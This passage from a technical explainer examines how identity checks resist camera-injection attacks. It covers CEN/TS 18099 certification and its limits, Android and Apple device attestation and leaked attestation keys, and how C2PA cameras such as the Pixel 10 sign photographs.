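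Verigram's loosest setting rejects 14.6% of genuine users, just within the example limit of 15%. But it also accepts one virtual camera attack in ten, so it would almost certainly fail a test in which one repeatable attack is enough to fail a product. The stricter settings would fail because they reject too many genuine users. The 15% limit is also generous to sellers, since a product could pass while rejecting one genuine user in seven.

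### What the test leaves out

The specification excludes presentation attacks and attacks on other parts of the system, such as the stored reference face. It also excludes injected images that the system rejects only for poor quality.

The most important exclusion from both CEN/TS 18099 and the ISO draft is the evaluation of how well a product implements cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, which are protected chips that hold keys. Yet the ISO draft says that an app has no sure way to verify that its data came from the trusted camera, and that defences against the method of injection therefore usually depend on cryptography. A laboratory can still find that an attack gets past the whole product, but its test does not establish whether the keys are safe or whether the chip signs only what it should.

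There are practical reasons for leaving out the secure chip. Evaluating one takes different skills and equipment from making deepfakes, and a company that sells face checks rarely makes the chip. A buyer who wants assurance about the chip needs separate evidence.

### Reading a perfect score

Several companies have announced complete success against injection attacks. Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in an evaluation by the laboratory BixeLab (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*). Persona (2026) announced a "High" certificate in November.

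A perfect test score is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed unless the number of attempts is known. If 100 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. Real attacks may succeed more often than these limits suggest, because criminals don't choose their attacks at random from the laboratory's list.

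The certificates are better understood as useful evidence that competent testers tried to bypass the system and failed within the test's limits on time and difficulty. They do not contradict the bypasses found by Borgogno and Bernardo, who spent eight months on the work and had no such limits.

A certificate also applies only to the product the laboratory tested. Persona's covers its software kit for Android apps. If a bank uses the certified kit in its app but also accepts applications through a browser, attackers can choose the browser, which the World Economic Forum's researchers found the easier target.

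Published certificates may make the market look better than it is. Under the ISO draft, the laboratory gives its report to the developer, who decides whether to publish it. A developer whose product fails can improve it and try again without disclosing the failure.

### The "2026 edition" and the ISO standard

Sellers and laboratories cite CEN/TS 18099 with different years, but they almost certainly mean the same test. CEN, the European standards committee, published the text in November 2024 and requires its national members to make it available in their own countries. The Slovenian edition is dated 2025 and states that it is identical to the 2024 text.

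The Swedish standards institute approved its first edition of *Biometric data injection attack detection* on 16 February 2026. It has the same scope and length (37 pages) as CEN's 2024 original, which a catalogue entry lists as CEN's latest version. Compliance with the 2026 edition therefore doesn't mean that a company has passed a newer or harder test.

A substantive revision may come later. CEN approved the specification for provisional use for an initial three years, and planned to ask its members after two years, in late 2026, whether to convert it into a full European Standard.

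The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is further behind. ISO's members accepted the project in a vote that closed in December 2024, and Hughes expected the work to take three years. He hoped for a draft stable enough to build on by January 2026, but in mid-2026 ISO's public entry for *Biometric data injection attack detection* still showed a working draft. The entry had not changed since comments on the first draft closed in June 2025, although a working group can make progress before the official stage changes. Experts were still discussing a minimum list of attack methods, according to Biometric Update's report on the European Association for Biometrics. iBeta expects publication in 2027, which fits Hughes's original estimate.

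### What regulators require

European regulators have made injection testing mandatory without waiting for ISO. The requirement is in standard 119 461 for identity checks, from the European standards body ETSI, which refers to CEN/TS 18099. The rules apply to qualified trust service providers, the companies that issue electronic signatures with full legal force in the EU. These companies had to align with the EU's revised identity law by 21 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, gives the end of the year as the deadline for the biometric tests.

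The test also affects the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app for proving one's identity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) covers people who join remotely with an electronic identity below the highest level of assurance and so need additional checks. Biometric Update reports that these checks require a "High" injection certificate. In 2025, it reported two national agencies' argument that presentation and injection detection were both necessary, along with random challenges.

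NIST takes a looser approach in the US. Besides looking for virtual cameras, emulators and altered phones, identity services must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. If staff conduct the check by video, the service must train them to notice delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone, and the check must include random requests to the applicant.

NIST names a test standard and sets a maximum error rate for presentation attacks, but does neither for injection attacks. This is understandable, because when NIST published its guidelines in July 2025, the European specification was less than a year old and ISO had only a first draft. But without a standard or a maximum error rate, two services with very different detectors can meet the same requirement.

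NIST partly makes up for this by requiring disclosure. A service must test its image analysis on forged and genuine media, document how often it misses forgeries, and give that figure on request to organisations that rely on its checks. It must also have independent testers examine its attack detection periodically, and assess its biometric technology under realistic conditions, including the devices its users are likely to have. A bank can therefore ask its supplier how often it misses forgeries, but NIST sets no maximum to compare the answer with.

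## What can a device prove about itself to a distant server?

A detector estimates how likely it is that footage came from a real camera. Device attestation instead gives the bank's server a signed statement, and the server can check the signature exactly. The statement is hard to forge but contains no information about the camera.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose someone applies for an account through the bank's Android app. The app contacts the bank's server, which replies with a challenge, a random number that the server will accept only once. The phone has to include this number in its statement. Otherwise an attacker could copy a statement from a phone that hasn't been tampered with and send it again later.

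The app then asks the phone to create a key pair in its secure enclave, which may be a trusted execution environment within the main processor or a dedicated security chip called StrongBox. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* rates both as highly resistant to remote attacks, but the trusted execution environment as only moderately resistant to direct attacks on the hardware. Resistance to hardware attacks matters in an identity check because the attacker may own the phone.

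The hardware next produces a statement that contains the new public key, the challenge and some facts about the phone, and signs it with a separate attestation key. The phone sends the statement to the server with a chain of certificates. Each certificate confirms the key that signed the one below it, up to Google's root key. The server already has its own copy of Google's public root key, so an attacker can't substitute another.

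Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* has the server check every signature, confirm that the root is Google's, and look up each certificate on Google's list of revoked ones. Google warns developers not to run these checks on the phone, where compromised software could approve a false statement. Checking the root is essential because phones that launched with Android versions before 7.0 can sign statements in the same format with a key that anyone can take from Android's public source code.

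If the signatures are valid, the server reads the contents and decides whether to continue. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security company, lists common mistakes at this step, such as ignoring the challenge, trusting an app's name without checking who signed the app, and relying only on the date of the last security update.

Apple's version, App Attest, differs in one important way. The phone sends its data to an Apple service, which validates the data and returns the attestation. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* gives the calculation that ties the result to the challenge. Let *c* be the challenge, *A* the data about the app and its key, and *H* the SHA-256 hash function. The server computes

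*n* = *H*(*A* ‖ *H*(*c*)),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and compares *n* with a value in the certificate. If an attacker has changed the data or reused an old challenge, the two don't match.

The server then stores the phone's public key, and the app can use the private key to sign later messages, which Apple calls assertions. For a selfie, the app can sign the hash of the image together with a new challenge. Each assertion also contains a counter that has to rise, so if the server last received number 7, it will reject a second copy of that message.

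### What the three systems report

Android Key Attestation, the system in the bank example, gives the server detailed facts about the device, which the server must then interpret. Many concern the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. A locked boot loader starts only system software with an approved signature. The statement records whether the boot loader was locked, whether the startup checks succeeded, and whose key signed the software.

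Google Play Integrity builds on the same hardware statements but sends the bank a verdict. In May 2025, Google tightened its rules for phones running Android 13 or later, as Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains. A phone gets the "device" label if it is a certified model with a locked boot loader and the manufacturer's certified system. The "strong" label also requires a security update within the past year. The "basic" label requires only a physical Android device with key attestation, which may have an unlocked boot loader.

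App Attest mainly covers the app. It shows the server which developer and app the key belongs to. Since iOS 27, it also gives the app's version and how the user obtained the app, such as through the App Store.

| | Android Key Attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the device | The bank's server | Google | Apple, before the bank's server checks the result |
| Startup | Boot loader lock, result of the startup checks, hash of the startup software | Part of the "device" label | Apple checks a snapshot of the hardware from startup |
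| System version and updates | Version, with separate update dates for the system, vendor software and kernel | "Strong" label means an update within a year; version available on request | Not among the fields that Apple tells servers to check |
| App identity | Name, version and signing certificate, as Android reports them | Whether Google Play recognises the app | Developer and app identifier, version, source |
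| Origin of camera footage | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Not all of the detail in Android's own statement comes from the protected hardware. The hardware supplies the startup state, but Android supplies the app's identity, which the Android Open Source Project calls the platform's "belief". If an attacker controls Android, the identity may be false. The statement also describes the phone as it was when it created the key, which could be months before the selfie.

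Play Integrity is simpler to use, but the bank has to accept Google's judgement. Google can also report other risks, such as an app that can capture the screen or control the phone. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* advises against relying on the service as the only defence.

The German interior ministry's guidelines for the country's digital identity wallet are strict. Google Play must recognise the app, the app must have the right signing certificate and be recent enough, and the phone must have the "strong" label on Android 13 or later, or the "device" label on Android 9 to 12. The guidelines mention Key Attestation as an alternative that could also support versions of Android without Google's services.

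Few apps request Android's hardware statement themselves. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of Android apps, found 2,724 calls requesting one, equal to 0.98% of the keys the apps created. A January 2021 scan of 112,886 apps found five that used key attestation. Neither figure measures how many apps use Play Integrity, and many keys protect things that no server needs to verify. But the figures suggest that a bank shouldn't assume its supplier uses attestation just because phones support it.

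### A phone that started correctly can still be compromised

Suppose a phone starts at 8 a.m. with genuine software, and at 9 a.m. an attacker uses a flaw in Android to gain root access. If the bank asks for an attestation at 10 a.m., the phone can still truthfully report a locked boot loader and a successful startup, because those facts describe what happened at 8 a.m.

Apple acknowledges the same limit in *DeviceCheck*, which warns that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), an Apple talk for developers, explains that the device data are a snapshot from startup. The startup checks also depend on a root of trust, which the paper *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* identifies as the first boot loader.

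The date of the last security update gives some indirect evidence about the running system. According to the *Attestation compatibility guide* from the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, even an attacker who gains root access after startup can't trivially falsify this date, because the hardware signs it. The server can therefore determine which published flaws the phone has not fixed, and refuse a phone that is badly out of date. But Google's "strong" label accepts phones whose last update is almost a year old, and updates don't fix flaws that only attackers know about.

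A stricter limit would protect the bank better but turn away more honest applicants. Google estimated that the one-year rule, announced in December 2024 (Android Developers Blog, 2024), would reduce the number of responses with the "strong" label by about 14.5%. Google based this estimate on averages, so a bank whose customers keep old phones could see a larger drop.

Continuous checks of the running app would narrow the gap, but they take a lot of processing time. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains that current systems check an app when it loads and do little once it is running. A separate program could monitor the app, but the processor would have to keep switching between the two. The researchers, from Huawei and universities in Switzerland and Thailand, used a new feature of ARM processors, the type in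 most phones, to put a protected monitor inside the app's own memory. Its overhead was roughly 10 times lower than that of a separate process in one test and 50 times lower in another.

This would help against an attacker who takes over the app. It wouldn't expose one who has taken over the operating system, because the design relies on the core of the system remaining trustworthy after the startup check. An altered system could still feed false pictures to an app that is working correctly.

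### Why the signature doesn't cover the camera

The latest version of Android's attestation statement has more than 40 optional fields about keys, software and hardware identifiers, but none describes the camera or its footage. To conclude that a selfie came from the sensor, a bank has to assume that the genuine app takes pictures only from the system's camera service, and that this service passes on what the sensor recorded. Attestation gives good evidence about which app is running, but much weaker evidence for the second assumption.

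C2PA's attestation specification says that a trusted camera app on an Android phone could, among other things, "implicitly prove that an image was obtained from the sensor". That wording leaves unstated the two assumptions behind the proof. Google's Pixel 10 uses Android attestation when it obtains certificates for signing photographs. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) are more explicit that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

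An attacker who controls the running system does not need to copy the private key. They can feed false frames to the genuine app, which will obtain a valid signature for those frames as usual.

An attacker can also use one phone to attest for others. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a developer named Lou asked Apple how App Attest could give assurance of "a secure Apple device" when Apple's talk also said that a compromised device could still pass. An Apple engineer replied that someone might set up a device to produce genuine attestations and relay them to illegitimate copies of the app elsewhere. The copies can't use the key, so the original device has to keep signing for them.

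Apple and Google both try to detect phones used for many false applicants by counting recent activity. Apple gives the bank an approximate number of keys that one device has attested for the bank's app in the past 30 days, and Google can report unusually high activity in the past hour. These counts can expose a phone used for hundreds of false applicants, but a phone used for only a few looks much like one whose owner has reinstalled the app several times. Apple advises developers to investigate high counts and not to block users on that basis alone.

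### Which injection attacks become harder

Attestation is most useful against emulators. An emulator has no protected chip with a key certified under Google's or Apple's root, so an attacker needs a real phone or a leaked key to produce a valid statement. Google warns that a phone with only the "basic" label may be relaying for a virtual copy of Android, so a bank that wants to keep emulators out should require at least the "device" label.

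Attestation also makes altered apps easier to reject. Someone who changes the bank's app to replace the camera feed has to sign the new version with a different key, so the signing certificate in the attestation will no longer match the bank's. An attacker who unlocks the boot loader to install an altered system changes the reported startup state. This probably helps explain why the injection tools in the World Economic Forum's study generally failed against apps that test their own integrity.

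If the app signs each image, it is harder for an attacker to bypass the app and send a file directly to the server. With Play Integrity, the app can include a hash of its request in the verdict it asks for. The server then compares that hash with a hash of the request it received, and the two won't match if the selfie was swapped. A bank doesn't get this protection if it obtains a verdict when the app opens but doesn't tie it to the selfie.

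An attacker can still replace the footage before it reaches a genuine app on a phone that started correctly. One way is to take over the operating system after startup. Another, if the device accepts an external camera, is to supply false video through a cable, which leaves the startup software and the app unchanged. Attestation does not prevent presentation attacks either.

Attestation also helps against the Android toolkit that Cybernews obtained. An app that only reads the phone's model and security status from Android will get the toolkit's false values, but an attacker has to do more to fool a server that requires a hardware signature.

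### Why phones fare better than PCs

Phone makers restrict what owners can do with the operating system. Apps run separately from one another and normally can't replace a system component such as the camera service. Removing these restrictions usually leaves evidence in the startup state. On a PC, by contrast, the owner has administrator rights and can install a virtual camera, which has ordinary uses such as adding a background to a video call.

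Many PCs have a root of trust in the form of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate chip or protected firmware. As the PC starts, it records hashes of the software that loads, and the TPM can sign this record together with data from a program. But the record mainly covers startup. A PC with an ordinary virtual camera may have started exactly as its maker intended, so the record would give the server no reason to reject it.

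PCs mostly lack a chain that continues from the startup software to a particular app. Joia Neto and colleagues write that x86, the processor design in most Windows PCs, does not have the hardware support for this that ARM devices have. The difference arose partly because PC makers never had the control over software that phone makers built in from the start. Google also gives its PC games service a "virtual" label, separate from the phone verdicts.

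Apple extended App Attest from iPhones to Macs with macOS 27 in 2026. A Mac's attestation shows whether two protections were on: full security mode, which verifies the operating system, and System Integrity Protection, which stops unauthorised code from running and protects system files. Both are on by default, and if the owner turns either off, a bank that checks the attestation will see that. Having both on does not prove that a video feed came from the Mac's camera.

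A website can use very little of this. App Attest identifies an app by its developer, but a bank's web page runs in another company's browser. In the forum thread *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*, an Apple engineer confirms that only full Mac apps can use the service, not background programs or system extensions. Play Integrity similarly handles requests from Android apps and requires Google Play on the device.

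A web page can request camera access, read the camera's name and settings, and run timing tests like Verigram's. It can also have the device create a passkey, a login key that may be stored in protected hardware. The passkey can show that the same key holder has returned, but not where the video comes from. A bank that wants attestation therefore has to send all its applicants to its app.

### When attestation keys leak

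Everything so far assumes that the attestation key has stayed secret. An attacker who obtains a key can use any computer to sign a false statement describing a phone with a locked boot loader and recent updates, and the certificate chain will still lead to Google's root.

Android's original system made this more likely, because manufacturers handled the private keys. They had to install a Google-issued key in every phone they produced with Android 8.0 or later, and all the phones in a batch shared the same key. Google (2019) described its process for revoking these keys after accidental disclosure, mishandling or suspected extraction by an attacker.

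Sharing an attestation key across a batch of phones protects privacy, because a server can't use the key to tell one phone from another. But A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* (a keybox is a file that holds attestation keys and their certificates) points out that revoking a shared key affects the entire batch. If 100,000 phones share a key and one copy leaks, Google can either leave the forger's statements valid or revoke the key and make 100,000 honest phones fail the check.

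Google says it usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones are affected. It learns of leaks from keys posted on social media or other public sites, from security researchers, and from unusual attestation data.

According to A-SIT Plus, Google's public list contains many certificates whose keys leaked. The list includes each certificate's serial number, its status and sometimes a reason, but not when the key leaked or how many phones were affected. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the list how long criminals used a key before Google revoked it.

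Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (August 2026) reports that leaked keys were in circulation, passed both Play Integrity and Key Attestation, and enabled fraud against remote identity checks. Licel says it detects keys in malicious use about two months earlier, on average, than the standard checks do. The company sells this information to clients and gives no number of keys or cases, so the two-month figure calls for caution. The figure is compatible with Google's "several days", because Google counts from when it discovers a leak.

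Google's lasting remedy is remote key provisioning, which the Android Developers Blog (2022) announced in March. The factory now reads only a public key from each phone instead of installing a private attestation key, so it holds no private keys that could leak. Google later uses the public key to recognise the phone and send it short-lived certificates over the internet. Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting others. It also tells the server roughly how many certificates a phone has received in the past 30 days, and a very large number may indicate abuse.

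The change has taken longer than planned. Google made remote provisioning optional in Android 12 and intended to require it in Android 13. According to one of its current documents, Android 15 requires all devices to support it, but according to another, support was still optional in that version. It is the only method for phones that launch with Android 16. Google also introduced a new root key in February 2026, and since 10 April phones with remote provisioning have used only that root, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. A bank that had not added the new root to its server by then would have rejected valid statements from those phones.

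Older phones keep their factory keys. Some certificates for phones launched before 2021 have already expired, but Google advises servers to keep accepting them unless they appear on the revocation list. This is reasonable, because owners cannot replace the keys and would be shut out if servers refused them. However, a forger with an unrevoked factory key can pose as an old phone for as long as banks accept these keys.

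## How does a camera sign a photo under C2PA?

A camera that follows the C2PA standard puts its evidence in the picture file, in a signed record called a manifest. The public name for these records is Content Credentials. The evidence is in the file because someone who finds a news photograph online two years later can't send the camera a fresh challenge, as a bank's server can with a phone.

### From the shutter to the signature

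A photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera, which saves it as a JPEG. The camera then writes statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that records information about itself, a thumbnail, and hashes of the photograph. There are about 20 standard types of assertion, and two are compulsory, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, contains a hash that ties the manifest to this file.

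Next, the camera builds a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches the certificate for the matching public key.

Let *F* be the bytes of the file outside the manifest and *H* the hash function. The camera computes *H*(*F*) and writes it into the hard binding, *A*₁. If the other assertions are *A*₂ to *A*ₙ, the claim *C* and the signature *s* are

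*C* = [*H*(*A*₁), *H*(*A*₂), …, *H*(*A*ₙ)]

*s* = Sign(*C*).

The camera signs only the claim, but the signature also protects the picture, because the claim contains a hash of *A*₁ and *A*₁ contains a hash of the picture.

The signature protects some information that the signer does not vouch for. The claim separates "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption that the photographer typed. If the flood photo's GPS position is only in the ordinary metadata that cameras add to photos, a valid hash shows that nobody has changed the position since signing, but the signer is not responsible for its accuracy. The signer takes responsibility only by copying the position into a created assertion.

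### Why the signature needs a date

A manifest with no reliable date stops being valid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the camera can send a hash derived from its signature to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back as a trusted timestamp, without ever seeing the photograph.

Suppose the camera's certificate is valid only for 2026, the camera signs the flood picture in June of that year, and a reader checks it in 2028. Without a timestamp, the validator (the software that checks the manifest) tests the certificate, which has expired by then, against the date of the check and rejects the manifest. If the manifest has a timestamp, the validator uses the June 2026 date instead and accepts the manifest.

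A timestamp also limits the damage from a stolen key. If a thief takes the key in July and the issuer revokes the certificate from that date, a validator can still accept the June photograph and reject anything with an August timestamp. If the thief leaves out the timestamp, the validator uses the current date, when the certificate is no longer valid. This works only if the validator learns of the revocation, and C2PA makes the online check optional, partly because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is looking at.

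A camera with no internet connection can sign a photo immediately, and other software can add a timestamp later if the certificate hasn't expired. That timestamp shows only that the signature existed by the later date. The camera can also record the time on its own clock, but C2PA does not use that time to decide whether the certificate was valid.

### What the validator recomputes

A validator looks for the last manifest in the file, which should describe the picture in its current form. It checks the claim's signature with the public key in the certificate. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim, then hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding. It also checks the timestamp and the certificate.

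If someone changes even one covered pixel in the flood picture, the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one. A forger can try to repair the mismatch, but each repair makes another check fail.

| What the forger changes | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| One pixel | The file doesn't match the hash in the hard binding |
| The pixel and the hard binding | The hard binding doesn't match its hash in the claim |
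| The pixel, the hard binding and the claim | The claim doesn't match the camera's signature |
| All of these, with a new signature from the forger's own key | The signature matches, but the certificate does not lead to a trusted authority |

To pass the last check as well, the forger needs a certified key or a certified camera that will sign the false picture.

Resizing a picture for a website breaks the hash match just as adding a person to the scene does, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was harmless or a forgery. Editing software that supports C2PA therefore validates the original picture, records the result, and creates a new manifest with a new hash. It keeps the camera's manifest inside the file as the record of an "ingredient".

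A reader of the edited picture can still verify the camera's signature on the old manifest. But the validator compares only the newest manifest with the pixels, because the edited file normally no longer contains the original pixels. C2PA says in its *FAQs* that without the ingredient's data, a validator can confirm only that an earlier validation took place. The reader of a cropped news photo therefore has to trust the editing software as well as the camera.

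Anyone can also delete the manifest, and C2PA acknowledges in its *Security Considerations* that the standard does not protect against this. A publisher can store a copy of the manifest online and link it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a pattern computed from the image). C2PA calls these links soft bindings. They help people find a lost manifest, but they cannot prove that the picture is unchanged because they can still match after small changes.

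### Who counts as a trusted signer

The validator can give a manifest three grades. "Well-Formed" means the software can read it without errors. "Valid" means the signature matches and the certificate was in date and not revoked. "Trusted" means the certificate also leads to an authority on one of the validator's trust lists. A forger who makes their own certificate might reach "Valid" but not "Trusted".

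Every C2PA validator must recognise the certificate authorities on the C2PA Trust List, and a separate list covers time-stamping authorities. Validators may also add other authorities and let users choose their own, so two validators can give the same photograph different grades without either being wrong.

Many early products used certificates from a temporary list, which C2PA planned to freeze on 1 January 2026. Pictures signed while those certificates were in date remain valid under the old trust model. C2PA encourages validators to distinguish them from pictures signed under the official list, which has stricter rules. A camera that still uses an old certificate needs a new one before the old one expires, or validators will not trust the pictures it takes afterwards.

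### What a trusted result means

A trusted result means the covered bytes have not changed since a product with a recognised certificate signed them. The C2PA white paper says that the system does not judge whether the recorded history is "true".

The result also doesn't identify the photographer, though the flood picture's manifest can show which kind of camera signed it. Since version 2.0 of the specification, the signer has been a device or program instead of a person or organisation, and the FAQs give privacy as the reason. Some user communities are developing extensions for people who want their names attached.

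Elsewhere in the FAQs, C2PA makes the much stronger claim that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which it considers infeasible. Its own *Security Considerations* contradicts this by describing an injection attack, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography. The attacker inserts data between the lens and the camera's processor so that the camera signs a fake image.

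C2PA has said its standard is "not a cure-all for misinformation". Some independent researchers are more critical. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

### The bytes that the signature leaves out

In a JPEG, the manifest comes before the image data and contains a hash of the file. This hash cannot cover the whole file, because writing it into the manifest would change the bytes that were hashed. C2PA solves this with an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the hash skips.

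In a file of 4,000,000 bytes, for example, the manifest might occupy bytes 1,001 to 41,000. The camera reserves that space, hashes the first 1,000 bytes and the last 3,959,000, and records the position and length of the gap in the hard binding. It then signs the claim and writes the manifest into the gap. Because the signature protects the hard binding, the validator would detect it if a forger later widened the gap.

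Most of the gap contains the manifest, which has its own hashes and signature. The rest may be padding, which someone could change without any check failing. The specification therefore makes the signing product responsible for ensuring that such changes cannot affect how software interprets the picture. It also recommends using a single exclusion range where possible, to prevent people from inserting material.

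A product can exclude other parts of the file as well. A validator reports these extra exclusions as information rather than errors, so a file can pass even if someone has rewritten some of its metadata, and a user who sees only a tick will not know that the metadata could have been changed.

One possible reason for an extra exclusion is privacy. If the camera left the GPS position out of the hash, the photographer could delete it before publication and keep a valid signature. But anyone else could also replace it with a false position, and the signature would still be valid. The specification recommends hashing metadata where possible to protect its integrity.

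C2PA lets an editor redact sensitive details by removing an assertion from an earlier manifest and declaring the removal in a new one. The validator then accepts that the assertion is missing. The picture's hash still matches because the manifest sits in an exclusion range, which the hash skips. Redaction can't remove the hard binding or the list of actions, so an editor can hide where a photo was taken but not the record that someone edited it.

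This is a better compromise than an unprotected GPS field, but the editor has to know what the manifest contains. The World Privacy Forum warns in a report on C2PA that cameras and other products generate many kinds of such data automatically. A GPS position in the ordinary metadata has to be deleted separately. Deleting it changes bytes that the hash covers, so the photographer needs software that can sign a new manifest for the changed file.

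### Two levels of assurance

A signature is only as reliable as the product that makes it. A program that stores its key in an ordinary file can produce the same kind of signature as a phone that stores its key in a secure chip. C2PA set up a conformance programme in 2025 to distinguish between such products. It covers products that sign or validate content, and the authorities that issue certificates.

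The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for developers, *C2PA conformance program*, explains how a company applies to the program. The company signs a legal agreement, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and describes how its product creates and stores keys and resists misuse. C2PA adds accepted products to a public list. Reviewing documents can show that a design is sound, but it is less likely to reveal a programming mistake than having a laboratory attack the product, as is done for identity checks under CEN/TS 18099.

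The programme has two assurance levels, and level 2 indicates greater confidence that a product's signatures reflect its intended behaviour. C2PA uses a product's design to set the highest level it can reach. The certificate authority then considers evidence about each copy that requests a certificate, so a copy on a less secure device may get a lower level.

The authority writes the level into an extra field of the certificate. Because the authority signs the certificate, a forger can't raise the level without invalidating the signature. The certificate also travels with the photograph, so a validator can read the level years later without consulting the product list.

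The level describes only how well a product protects its signing. Editing programs and AI image generators can also sign files under C2PA, so a viewer has to read the assertions to find out whether the product recorded the picture as a photograph.

C2PA (2026) dates version 2.3 of the specification to 5 January. Among other changes, that version added support for live video and let products declare which version they had used. In a fifth-anniversary post that February, C2PA (2026) called 2.3 the latest version. imgkey's *Specifications index*, an anonymous reference site, lists version 2.4 as current, so C2PA may have updated the specification since. The assurance levels are separate from the version number because they come from the conformance programme. Google said in September 2025 that it was helping C2PA define further levels that would require protection deeper in the hardware, but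 the developers' guide still lists only levels 1 and 2.

### How the Pixel 10 does it

Google's Pixel 10 is one example of level 2 in practice. Its camera app signs every JPEG photo it takes. Lynch and Hanna describe the design in detail.

The phone creates and stores its signing keys in the Titan M2, a separate security chip. The chip holds the top grade for resistance to attack (AVA_VAN.5) under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Someone who takes over Android should therefore be unable to copy a key out of the chip.

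Google's certificate authority issues a certificate for a key only after the phone passes an attestation check like the one a bank can request. The check tests the phone's state and confirms that the key is inside the chip. Without the certificate, validators will not trust photographs signed with the key.

The Pixel 10 also helps protect photographers' anonymity by using each key and certificate for only one image. If a phone signed all its pictures with one key, anyone could tell from the public key that they came from the same phone. Someone who posted holiday photos under her own name and a protest photo anonymously would then reveal that she had taken both.

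This removes the link between the signatures, but the pictures may still be connected by other things, such as a location in the metadata or a recognisable room. Google also says it cannot connect the certificates to a user. It does not require an account for the request, and its policy is not to log information such as IP addresses. Outsiders can't tell from the photographs whether Google follows this policy, although anyone can confirm that two pictures have different keys.

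Using one key per picture probably makes revocation harder. If Google discovered that someone had been using a particular Pixel to sign false images, it could refuse to give that phone new certificates. But if Google really keeps no record linking the phone's old certificates, it can't easily revoke them all. Protecting honest photographers' privacy is a good reason to accept this drawback, but harder revocation makes it more important to stop a false image before the phone signs it.

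The Pixel 10 also contains its own time-stamping authority, so it can timestamp photos when it is offline and can't reach an external one. Its processor keeps a clock in a secure area, separate from the Android clock that the user can change. The phone sets the secure clock from a trusted source when it is online and signs a timestamp when the user presses the shutter. The clock keeps running without a connection as long as the phone stays switched on.

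This is useful for journalists and human rights investigators, who often work where there is no signal. But it means the same phone produces both the signature and the evidence of its date. An outside authority would be a more independent check, since an attacker who had compromised the phone would still have to deceive that authority about the time.

Google does not present any of this as a complete guarantee. Lynch and Hanna include a caveat about the integrity of the app and the operating system, and add that both need "the latest security patches". An attacker may take over Android after the phone has passed attestation, as with a bank's attestation check. The key then stays safe in the Titan M2, but the chip may sign a false picture.

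Viewers also depend heavily on one company, Google, which makes the phone, its operating system and the camera app, and runs the authority that certifies the keys. This lets Google secure the whole process unusually well, but a serious mistake by Google could affect several protections at once.

### Which other cameras sign

Cameras that sign photos went on sale before phones that do. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Leica and Nikon began to add C2PA support in 2022, followed by Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. Panasonic joined the standard's governing body in spring 2025, but that does not mean its cameras already signed photos.

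Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that Sony has since opened its service to individual photographers with compatible Alpha and Cinema Line cameras, who can buy a licence to share proof that a camera took a picture. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the service covered only still images, not video, in December 2026.

Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones sign only pictures that AI has made or edited. An ordinary photograph from the same phone has no manifest, so the photographer can't use C2PA to show that it came from a camera. PetaPixel called this approach "extremely misguided".

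Google gives a good reason for signing ordinary photographs too. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI images wrongly assume that every unlabelled image is real. Google instead wants the Pixel 10 to separate pictures with evidence of how they were made from pictures without it. This division is more honest, because pictures without evidence may be real or fake. However, viewers can't infer anything from a missing signature until far more cameras sign their photographs.

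It is hard to say how close that point is. C2PA claims more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but this figure counts organisations of many kinds, not cameras or signed photographs. A brand that supports C2PA may not offer signing on every model, and may charge for it. C2PA's public, searchable Conformance Explorer is a better guide for buyers because it lists individual conforming products.

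Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, the largest recent addition to signed photography, can sign photographs at the moment of capture. It is only partly a gain for C2PA, because InfoQ reports that it uses Apple's own signature, outside C2PA's trust model. Apple also starts the protection earlier in the capture process than the Pixel 10 does. In the announcement that Gregory quotes, Apple promises to make it easy to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw".

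## Does signing inside the image sensor close the gap?

Apple's promise is hard to keep because a sensor's raw readings must be processed into a picture before anyone can view them. The Pixel 10 and most earlier signing cameras sign the finished picture, so their signatures can authenticate only the pixels that reached their software. If an attacker has replaced the raw readings with false data on the way from the sensor, the camera processes the false data and signs the resulting picture.

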